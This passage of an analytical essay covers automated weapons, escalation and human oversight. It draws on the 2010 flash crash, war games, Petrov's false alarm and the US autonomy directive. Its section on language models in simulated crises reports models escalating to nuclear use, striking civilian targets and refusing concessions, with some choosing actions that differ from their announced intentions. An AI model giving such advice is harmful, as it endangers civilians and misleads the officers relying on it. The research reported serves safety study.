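Whether the exchange grows depends on how strongly each side responds. If both systems answer every attack with one 1.5 times as large, the seventh attack is about 11 times the size of the first. If one side does this but the other answers with attacks only 0.6 times as large, each full round shrinks the exchange by 10 per cent, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. One side can therefore damp an exchange without the other's agreement, though it may lose more by responding less. Expert participants in a war game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution reached a similar view about safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels. According to Breaking Defense, they concluded that the United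 States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them.

The example also assumes that the systems are allowed to fire at whoever attacked them, which many automated defences can't do. The Phalanx shoots at incoming missiles, not at the ship that launched them, so two ships with only a Phalanx each could not start a flash war. The danger comes mainly from allowing machines to retaliate.

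### The flash crash of 2010

Automated systems have already produced a loop like this in finance. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the crash began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index.

| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A fund company starts an automated sale of 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
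| 14:41–14:44 | The price falls about 3 per cent |
| 14:45:13–14:45:27 | High-speed trading firms trade 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 14:45:28 | The exchange's software halts trading in the contracts for five seconds |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| About 15:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices |

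The fund company had set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Nobody had planned this interaction between the programs, though each worked as its owner had designed it to.

The halt worked even though software triggered it without human supervision. Five seconds was too short for anyone to investigate, but it gave buyers a chance to return. The crash is therefore better evidence for automatic halts than for putting a person in charge of each decision.

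War has no common exchange that could halt both sides at once. Stock exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades after the flash crash, but nobody can cancel a missile strike. A trading firm that doubts its data can stop trading, as several did during the crash, but a ship that stops defending itself may sink. An enemy also has good reason to send false signals. US prosecutors accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the flash crash in this way, by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

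Physical forces move much more slowly than trades. Missiles take time to fly, launchers run out of ammunition, and commanders can use the delay. The high-speed firms traded 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds, while the batteries in the border example fired seven times in five minutes. The crash is a closer analogy for cyber and electronic warfare, where an automated response can take effect almost immediately.

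### RAND's game with autonomous forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game in which people played the United States, its allies and China, all with large numbers of autonomous systems. RAND concluded that the speed of those systems led players to escalate the conflict without intending to.

A move-by-move account of the game from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggests that speed was only part of the problem. On its AI's advice, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point to this and did not know how to interpret it. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and the two allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first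 deaths. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

The players probably saw attacking a machine as less serious than killing people, but it led to an attack that did kill people. RAND also judged escalation most likely when machines made the decisions and people were exposed to the fighting, as on China's side, and least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, but they left the initiative to China and withdrew their fleets at the end.

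Players also used autonomy settings to show resolve. For example, the United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy during an exercise, and China only watched. In a real crisis, this kind of signal could be dangerous because it works by giving up some of the control a commander might need later.

This was one game, so it can show how escalation might happen but not how often. It also depended on the players' ideas about future machines.

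### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can run many more wargames with language models in place of human players. Such models are more likely to advise a headquarters than to fire a weapon, so these studies mostly test an automated adviser's choices rather than the speed of an exchange.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that included negotiations and nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination, and scored actions by severity. Average scores were higher at the end than at the start for every model and scenario, though most of these increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's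 score in a scenario with no initial conflict rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Scores in some runs rose by more than half in a single turn.

In that scenario, GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, used nuclear weapons in 7 per cent of its actions. One of its explanations ended, "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 used nuclear weapons in about 0.2 per cent of its actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did.

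*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted this design to measure legal risk. Six copies of a model governed countries in an air conflict, and their options included strikes on hospitals, refugee camps and residential areas. In 30 simulations per model, at least one country struck a purely civilian target in 16.7 per cent of runs with Gemini-2.5, about a third with GPT-4o and 66.7 per cent with LLaMA-3.1.

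These strikes were a small share of the models' actions. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 per simulation, out of as many as 252 actions, or about 1.4 per cent. But the expected harm increased as the conflict went on, which a test with only one question per model would not have shown. For strikes on civilian sites and on infrastructure with both civilian and military uses, average simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

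In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, and 76 per cent of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

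GPT-5.2 behaved differently when a scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and lost all four it played against other models. It used them in every game with a deadline, and won six of eight against other models. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change, but a military that tested the model only in open-ended crises would have misjudged it. GPT-5.2's defeats also show the risk of one-sided restraint, since its opponents learned that they could escalate safely against it.

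A much larger test produced less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, varying the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. With threats included, the rate ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM.

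Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

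| Study | Models and runs | Measure | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 models, 150 simulations | Nuclear share of actions, scenario with no initial conflict | GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, 0% | GPT-4-Base, 7% |
| Drinkall | 3 models, 90 simulations | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Gemini-2.5, 16.7% | LLaMA-3.1, 66.7% |
| Payne | 3 models, 21 games | Games in which the model used tactical nuclear weapons | GPT-5.2, 64% | Claude Sonnet 4, 86% |
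| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models, about 380,000 answers | Crisis answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use | ERNIE, 8% | GLM, 23% |

### From simulations to real crises

GPT-5.2 was in both 2026 studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games but chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of whole games and the second is a share of single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 actions across both players. If each action had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 per cent of games of that length would include at least one.

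The rules of Payne's game also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Random accidents could make a nuclear-level action more severe, but never less. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that such accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action both times. Payne acknowledges this, and real accidents can make a crisis worse, but those two outcomes reflect the accident rule more than GPT-5.2's willingness to start an all-out war.

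The goals given to AI players can matter as much as the rules of the game. In a nuclear crisis game described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, so they can't say which difference from Payne's game mattered.

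Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' escalation to their training texts. Much of the published work on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, while private discussions of restraint seldom become public. This explanation is compatible with one based on the models' instructions, since a model that has learned many ways to coerce an opponent may use them mainly when it is told to win.

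*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in an existing war game design. Jensen and colleagues found that adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear choices for three of eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Better instructions might therefore make models more cautious, but a hurried officer could also make one more aggressive by describing a crisis differently.

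None of these simulations included the staff who would normally review a model's advice before an attack. A military lawyer would presumably reject a proposal to bomb a refugee camp. Staff might be less likely to reject a plausible case for a nuclear threat, particularly if the model had usually been right before. The studies can show what kinds of advice might reach a headquarters, but not how much of it officers would follow.

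It is also unclear how much worse the models are than people. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested a human group. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar games tend to be more cautious, and Jensen and colleagues cite a US–China game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. But people also escalate in war games, as RAND's players did. League and Dawson think games encourage human players to act more than they would in reality. A fair comparison would give people and models the same rules, goals and information.

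Developers have since released newer versions of the models in all these studies, so we can't infer much about current systems from the exact rates. The more useful finding is that the models were sensitive to deadlines, goals and repeated questions, and testers can check newer models for the same sensitivity. The studies are good evidence that one or two reassuring trials can't rule out dangerous advice, though only weak evidence that a deployed model would start a nuclear war.

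### Nuclear warning and Stanislav Petrov

A false nuclear alarm is especially dangerous because leaders may have only minutes to respond, and they can't recall a launched missile. As in air defence, real attacks are so rare that almost every peacetime alarm should be false. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being right. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 100, the same alarm has about a 91 per cent chance of being right. A crisis can therefore make leaders more willing to believe a faulty alarm.

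This can get worse when both countries have warning systems. If one country puts its nuclear forces on alert because of a false alarm, the other may detect the preparations and judge an attack more likely. Its response then seems to confirm the first country's fears. As in the border example, each side is then responding to real actions that began with an error.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Relations were tense, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier.

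Petrov later said that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars had not detected any missiles, although it was too early for them to have done so. He said he had not been certain. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had misled the satellites.

The case shows that a person can use knowledge from outside a system to reject a high-confidence alarm. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, argues that a machine in Petrov's place would have followed its programming. However, engineers could have programmed it to treat a warning of five missiles as suspect and wait for radar confirmation. A person's advantage is greatest in situations the engineers did not foresee.

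Petrov's reasoning would not have worked for every false alarm. In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on live American warning displays and showed a large Soviet attack, which is what Petrov would have expected a real attack to look like. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In that case, checking separate sensors was a better safeguard than judging whether the attack looked realistic.

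The case also doesn't prove that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have dismissed the alarm or waited for the radars. One success can't show how often officers get such decisions right. A sceptical officer would be a danger if the attack were real. The experiments on automation bias also give little reason to assume that most people would have doubted the computer.

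Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that replacing human critical thinking, empathy and intuition with AI in strategic decisions would be fundamentally destabilising. Most nuclear powers have said that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but software could still assess warnings of an attack. It could help if it compared satellite data with radar data and reported any disagreement. But if it relied only on the satellites that raised the alarm, it could make a false alarm look more reliable, as Maven may have done with the outdated record at Minab.

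## When a person can actually intervene

Stanislav Petrov could reject the false nuclear alarm of 1983 because he had several things at once. He had some minutes to think, his own idea of what a real attack would look like, and doubts about a new system. It was also his job to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and he could do so before anyone fired. A person supervising a weapon needs much the same:

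1. enough time to check the machine's output and act on the result;
2. information that does not come from the machine's own output;
3. an understanding of when the machine is likely to be wrong;
4. the authority to refuse without penalty;
5. a working means to stop the attack.

Supervisors can't supply most of these themselves. They depend on the force's equipment, training and orders.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reach a similar list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by asking when oversight reduces risk. They argue that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to prevent harm. The five conditions above leave out intention because they describe the supervisor's position, so someone who meets all five may still approve a bad target. Sterz and colleagues also warn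 of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) rates human control by whether people can understand, predict, audit and override a system and have time to do so, and gives override the most weight. These ratings help compare systems, but a good overall score could hide a missing condition, and one missing condition can make the others useless.

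### When one condition is missing

In October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun at a South African army training ground fired a burst that killed nine soldiers and injured 15. The defence minister told parliament that the burst lasted one-eighth of a second, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). A board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, as Semono reported, so this was not a software error. Soldiers could see where the gun was pointing without a screen, and nobody would have punished them for stopping it. But people take about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, so the burst would have ended before anyone could press an off switch.

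That conclusion depends on the minister's figure of an eighth of a second. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) relayed an early press report that an officer had tried to stop the gun while it fired hundreds of shells, which would have taken longer. If that report was right, the soldiers lacked a means to stop the gun.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision that went wrong for lack of independent information. Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, a machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded as a result. Ramos had the authority to withhold fire and knew the soldiers well, but another minute with the same reports would probably not have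 changed the decision. The three reports agreed, but they may have shared an error, for instance if the intercepts had led everyone to expect an enemy. A supervisor has the same problem when the map, the label and the recommendation on a screen all come from one database.

In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 after a tactical director ordered its launchers made ready. The director could have kept them on standby without more information about the track, but did not understand the system well enough to realise that making them ready would let them fire. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) compares people in this position to a novice archer, who holds the bow and wants to hit the target but can't guide the arrow there.

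Authority is harder to illustrate from public records, because refusals that people are afraid to make go unrecorded. In a hypothetical case, an analyst has half an hour to review a target, finds a playground in a recent picture, knows that the database is often out of date, and can delete the entry with one click. But the unit's commander has a daily quota and has already removed a colleague for deleting too many targets. The analyst may therefore approve the target despite knowing it is wrong.

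To intervene, a person needs a working means of stopping the attack. Suppose a pilot locks a drone on to a truck 1,000 metres away, about 36 seconds' flight, and then jamming cuts the link. A second drone, outside the jammed area, films an ambulance stopping beside the truck. The pilot has the time and authority to call off the attack, a separate view of the target, and a good idea of what the guidance software will do, but can't send a command to the first drone.

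### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often demand "meaningful human control", meaning that people should have enough information, time and power over a weapon to be responsible for its effects. The phrase doesn't specify how much is enough. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account that much later work builds on.

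The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop a person from responding to reasons, while brainwashing can make the process someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from this theory and apply both requirements to a larger process that includes a weapon and its operators, commanders and designers.

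The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts those reasons depend on. It is based on a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, if children were present at a target, the system would register them, and if no children were present, it would not. Both must hold in a reasonable range of circumstances, and the system must also change its behaviour as its commanders' reasons require.

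A system can do well in tests and still fail to track the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. It was right about those pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

A system can also respond to one person's reasons but not another's. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system may respond perfectly to immediate reasons but not to more distant ones. A drone that stays locked on the truck its pilot chose is following the pilot's latest instruction. If it continues after the ambulance arrives, it is not responding to the commander's standing reason to spare medical staff.

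The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The condition fails if programmers know a weapon's limits but think commanders are responsible, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something similar happened with Patriot, whose testers knew it had misclassified tracks while its crews believed this could not happen.

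Control in this sense doesn't make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it, which is why the commander is to blame.

Some critics object that the account lets people act too early. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a person must start each attack close to when it happens. A commander who switches on a weapon in the morning can't know who will walk in front of it in the afternoon.

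Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a person can control an attack without being close to it in time or space. An officer who presses a button whenever a light comes on is close to the attack but controls little, while a commander who understands the weapon and chooses where to use it may control much more. But they reject the view that following existing military procedures is enough. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to judge first, including the weapon's accuracy, whether it can operate lawfully in that place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. They doubt that commanders can currently make these judgments.

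The reply is convincing for weapons whose behaviour a commander can predict, such as a ship's gun on an empty sea. It is much weaker for a learned model used in a city, because the commander would need test evidence to predict what the model will do, and that evidence may not exist.

### Where the conditions hold

The table applies the five conditions to typical cases from earlier sections. The entries are judgements, and a particular unit may do better or worse.

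| Decision | Enough time | Independent information | Understanding of limits | Authority to refuse | Means to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship defence | No for guns (2–4 s); barely against ballistic missiles (9–20 s) | Limited: track and label may come from one system | Possible where the rules are fixed | Yes, though refusing may cost the ship | Yes, but often too slow |
| Drone defence by gun turret | About 14 s, enough for yes or no | Some, if the crew sees the camera picture | Partial: updates may change the errors | Yes | Yes |
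| Jammed attack drone | About 11–36 s after lock-on | No, unless another drone is watching | Partial | Yes | No |
| Planned strike list | Hours to years | Yes, if someone looks for it | Often weak when software merges many sources | Depends on the commander | Yes, at least until launch |
| Nuclear warning | About 10–30 min for the whole decision | Yes, if satellites and radars are separate | Partial: real attacks are unknown | Yes for leaders; officers may only advise | Yes before launch, none after |

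Critics' case for requiring human approval of each attack is strongest for planned strike lists, because a force could meet all five conditions by changing its own practices. It can slow down, show reviewers recent images and protect those who reject targets. The case is nearly as strong for nuclear warning, provided that leaders don't commit themselves to launching before the missiles land.

The crew of a ship's gun has too little time to intervene, and jamming cuts a drone pilot's link to the aircraft. Better orders alone would not solve either problem, but different equipment might, such as an airborne radar for the ship or a fibre-optic cable for the drone. Without such equipment, people must exercise control before the attack.

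### Setting limits beforehand

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes control through a weapon's design from a "finger on the button", meaning the power to stop an attack that has begun. *Meaningful human command* (2023) suggests that commanders could set "advance control directives" before deploying an autonomous weapon. This would make it easier to trace responsibility, because somebody would have to decide what the weapon may do and answer for it.

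A limit on area reduces the number of harmless objects a weapon meets:

*expected wrong attacks = harmless objects met × share mistaken for targets*

Suppose a weapon searches 100 square kilometres containing 200 civilian vehicles and 10 tanks. It mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles for tanks and recognises 90 per cent of the real ones. If it attacks everything it labels a tank, it will make 2 wrong attacks and 9 right ones on average. Halving the area at random halves both numbers, so 18 per cent of its attacks are still wrong. But if the commander knows of a smaller area with 8 tanks and only 5 civilian vehicles, the weapon will average 0.05 wrong attacks and 7.2 right ones, so under 1 per cent of its attacks are wrong. Limiting the search area works much better when the commander knows where the enemy is, though in this example the two tanks outside the area escape.

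Limits on duration are needed because that knowledge goes out of date. A road that was empty of civilians at noon may be full of refugees by two o'clock. With a ten-minute limit, the commander can rely on a recent look at the area, but the weapon may expire before a target appears. The force then loses an expensive weapon or has to launch another.

Limits on target type can exclude whole classes of mistakes. A ship's gun that may fire only at objects flying towards the ship below 50 metres would be very unlikely to hit an airliner. It would also not fire at a missile diving from above, and an enemy who learned the rule would use such missiles. Limits based on simple measurements, such as height, are easier to test than limits based on how a model labels the target, but they suit fewer situations.

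A cap on shots matters most when errors come in clusters. If 100 drones shared a flaw but the whole group had to stop for human review after five attacks in total, they could make at most five wrong attacks before the review, instead of 100. But if a ship's defensive gun reaches its cap, the ship may be open to the next missile. A cap therefore suits offensive weapons better than defensive ones, except where a defensive system may also retaliate.

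Crews can also leave automatic fire off until an attack begins. This raises the base rate of real threats while automatic fire is on, so a larger share of the system's alarms will be correct. But someone has to recognise the attack in time, and the only warning may be a missile skimming the sea. The method also protects friendly aircraft less than it seems to, because they may return during the attack, as happened with the two jets that the Gettysburg fired at.

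A drone can be set to abort its attack if it loses contact. This prevents the attack on the ambulance but lets an enemy defeat the drone with a jammer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, considers lost communications the strongest military case for removing the person, but also considers errors especially dangerous then because nobody can recall the weapon. The safest default depends on the weapon. A drone carrying explosives may hurt someone when it falls, and a ship's gun that shuts down whenever it loses contact with the control room would leave the crew defenceless.

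A system can also halt after an anomaly, such as ten times the usual number of targets or two sensors that disagree. Automatic halts helped in the flash crash of 2010, but an enemy could send decoys to trigger one just before a real attack. Pausing only part of the system would leave less of the defence inactive. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes interventions that temporarily change part of an automated process without shutting it down. For example, a driver might pause automatic parking while small children pass. An air-defence crew could similarly block fire in one sector for five minutes while friendly aircraft return.

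Herrmann wants such interventions to end automatically so that users can't forget to switch the system back. This is sensible for parking but riskier for weapons, since the battery would begin firing into the sector again even if an aircraft was late. A weapon should probably stay in the more restrictive mode until someone deliberately changes it, although a crew that forgets will have a gap in its defences.

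### Control at the design stage

Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-minute human overrides are the least reliable way to correct a military AI system. He imagines soldiers who have heard only that a threat involves a white van and must judge any van they see by its movements, timing and surroundings. If those clues are regular enough to guide a person, he argues, engineers could build them into a model. If the situation is too unusual for a model trained on many operations, he sees little reason to expect a tired soldier to do better.

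Santoro wants commanders and political leaders to decide beforehand how the system should balance missed threats against attacks on harmless people. A simple version of the rule would be:

*attack only if the probability that the target is hostile > harm of a wrong attack ÷ (harm of a wrong attack + harm of a missed threat)*

If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a missed threat, the probability that the target is hostile has to exceed 90 per cent before an attack. Suppose the city has 200 white vans and one carries explosives. The colour alone gives a probability of 0.5 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, the van's other features would have to be about 1,800 times as likely in the hostile van as in a harmless one. Writing the rule down in advance shows how strong the evidence must be, which a frightened soldier might not work out.

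Setting the balance beforehand works only as well as the testing behind the probability scores. If those scores were as overconfident as the ones in the 2021 Air Force test, a weapon that applied a careful threshold could still attack the wrong object three times out of four.

There may also not always be one right balance to set. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) argues that reasons often make neither of two options better, nor the two equally good. He says this problem remains even if designers give a system explicit moral boundaries, because several choices may be acceptable within them. One reasonable commander might consider a wrong attack five times as bad as a missed threat, while another might consider it fifty times as bad. The rule still needs a number, and a person with the authority to answer for it should choose it, not an engineer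 adjusting a setting.

Santoro does keep people involved during operations, as monitors who look for signs that the whole system is failing. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they look for patterns that may lead to retraining. Patterns take time to appear. If a system's error rate rose from 1 to 10 per cent, a monitor would on average see the first wrong attack only after ten attacks, and one error would not prove much. Someone would also have to find out that the attack was wrong. Such monitoring can limit a long series of errors, but it does little to protect the first victims.

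Ramos, who writes for the same institute, thinks people should keep the final decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that telling these apart takes judgement that AI structurally lacks. But Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or at high altitude, and that software that flagged contradictions might have helped in 2009.

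The two essays conflict less than they first appear to. Santoro argues mainly against an override by someone who has very little time and no more information than the machine. Such a person fails to meet two of the five conditions. The argument doesn't apply to an analyst with half an hour and a recent picture of the school in Minab.

### Making supervisors engage

In *Losing the Loop*, a two-part essay from the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) want forces to build active human involvement into their procedures. They describe five levels of autonomy, from software that sorts data to systems that adapt and act by themselves. At the middle level, where a person supervises a machine that carries out limited tasks, they consider passive monitoring inadequate and call for "structured intervention points and enforced review cycles". Their model includes mandatory human approval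 at set escalation thresholds, outputs people can interpret, and decision logs others can audit.

A threshold like this could have stopped the imaginary border exchange in the previous section. If country B's battery had needed approval for its first shot into country A, an officer could have taken five minutes to find out that the warning shots were harmless. The battery could still have shot down incoming missiles by itself. But if the attack had been real, A might have destroyed the battery before it got approval to return fire.

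If logs for strike lists recorded how long a reviewer spent on each name, what evidence the reviewer opened and how many names the team rejected, investigators could examine the dispute over the Lavender system in Gaza using more than testimony. But even with an enforced checkpoint, reviewers can end up approving targets without examining them. Faas and colleagues found that people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between their actions and a drone crash. A checkpoint should therefore offer a real alternative, such as sending the target back for new pictures. A force could also insert known errors into training lists and measure how many its reviewers catch.

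Annett and Giordano give no test results or decision times, so their essay can't show that enforced review catches more mistakes. For the highest level of autonomy they describe, they too rely on testing before deployment and limits in doctrine, because humans no longer make judgements at the point of action. Their proposal is strongest where supervisors already have time for a review but tend to skip it.

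### Would five seconds be enough?

In April 2026 ARI proposed that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that can't tolerate delay would be exempt. ARI also wants AI systems to pass certification before the military buys them, with a document listing gaps in their training data, known failures, and unsuitable uses.

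ARI describes five seconds as a deliberately low minimum. According to its report, people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation. Their understanding improves with up to about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less and less. ARI accepts that operators also need training, well-designed displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

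The evidence for the number is thin. One of the two studies that ARI cites for these limits, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), is about driving. In it, 34 people watched animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, but none lasting five. After each clip, they placed the other cars on a plan of the road and estimated the cars' relative speeds. Their memory of the layout stopped improving somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20.

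The result for speed matters in air defence, where an object's movement may be the best clue to what it is, as in the Vincennes case. Lu and colleagues also summarise other driving studies, which give mixed support for five seconds. In one, drivers who had five or eight seconds to take over from an automated car handled a hazard much more safely than those who had two. In another, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as when they were already driving. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research in which visually distracted drivers took about seven seconds to regain awareness.

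Training might make an officer faster than a driver, but the officer may be looking at symbols instead of the objects themselves, which could make the task harder. ARI's number also doesn't fit well with its own report, which says that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator can't process a recommendation and override it, so the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless.

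Five seconds could be enough for one prepared check. An operator who is already watching could see whether an aircraft has answered an identification signal, whether a second radar shows the same track, or whether a target lies inside a marked hospital zone. The system would have to display the answer without the operator searching for it, and the operator would need to know beforehand how to respond. Andrews and colleagues roughly estimate four seconds for a veto and six for an approval, which suggests that five seconds is enough to stop something obviously wrong but short for a considered approval. It is too little time to call a colleague, compare old and new pictures, or work out why two sensors disagree.

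An operator would also have less time per target if several attacks were pending at once. If four countdowns run at the same time, the operator has 1.25 seconds for each. A useful law would have to guarantee each operator a set time per target or limit how many attacks one person may supervise.

Many of the cases that worry critics would fall outside the rule or satisfy it easily. Ship guns would probably be exempt. A jammed drone could wait five seconds, but nobody could send it a command in that time. A person already approves the targets on a strike list, and the reported 20-second reviews in Gaza were four times the five-second minimum. The rule would matter most for offensive weapons with a working link, such as a drone circling an area in search of vehicles. Such a drone would seldom lose its target in five seconds, and its operator might notice in that time that the target is a bus.

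ARI also argues that a legal minimum, whatever its length, would make human involvement the default, so a commander who wanted to remove it would have to justify the exception. That default could matter more than the five seconds themselves, as long as waivers stay rare. If commanders routinely asked for waivers, Congress would at least learn how often the military considers a person too slow.

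## What the rules require of human oversight

No American rule in force guarantees a supervisor a minimum amount of time before an autonomous weapon attacks. The main rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, does not require a human in the loop. Officials must make sure that people can exercise judgement over a weapon's use, but that judgement can come hours before the attack, when a commander decides where to send the weapon and what it may hit.

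### The directive's standard

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2016 statement that Tan cites, the US Mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on where a force uses the weapon. Ash Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued the first version of the directive in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks approved the current one in January 2023.

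The rules do not set a single standard for human oversight, and for good reason. A gun crew with three seconds to act needs different arrangements from a pilot circling a town with a drone. But the text also gives officials no way to settle a disagreement about whether a weapon may search a town by itself for ten minutes.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, though it may be how American forces have worked so far. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks "without further intervention by an operator" and then sets out how to get one approved. Tan knows of no reports that the United States has fielded an offensive one, though the Pentagon has never directly denied it.

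The rules require the weapon to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or prompt the operator for further input. Its displays must show trained operators what the system is doing and which actions they are responsible for, with clear steps for switching functions off. The armed services must teach crews and commanders how the weapon behaves in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes.

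Training like this might have helped the tactical director whose order let a Patriot battery fire in 2003, but it would have been less useful to the crew whose software mislabelled the Tornado. The directive doesn't call for a second sensor or any other evidence from outside the weapon that could expose such an error.

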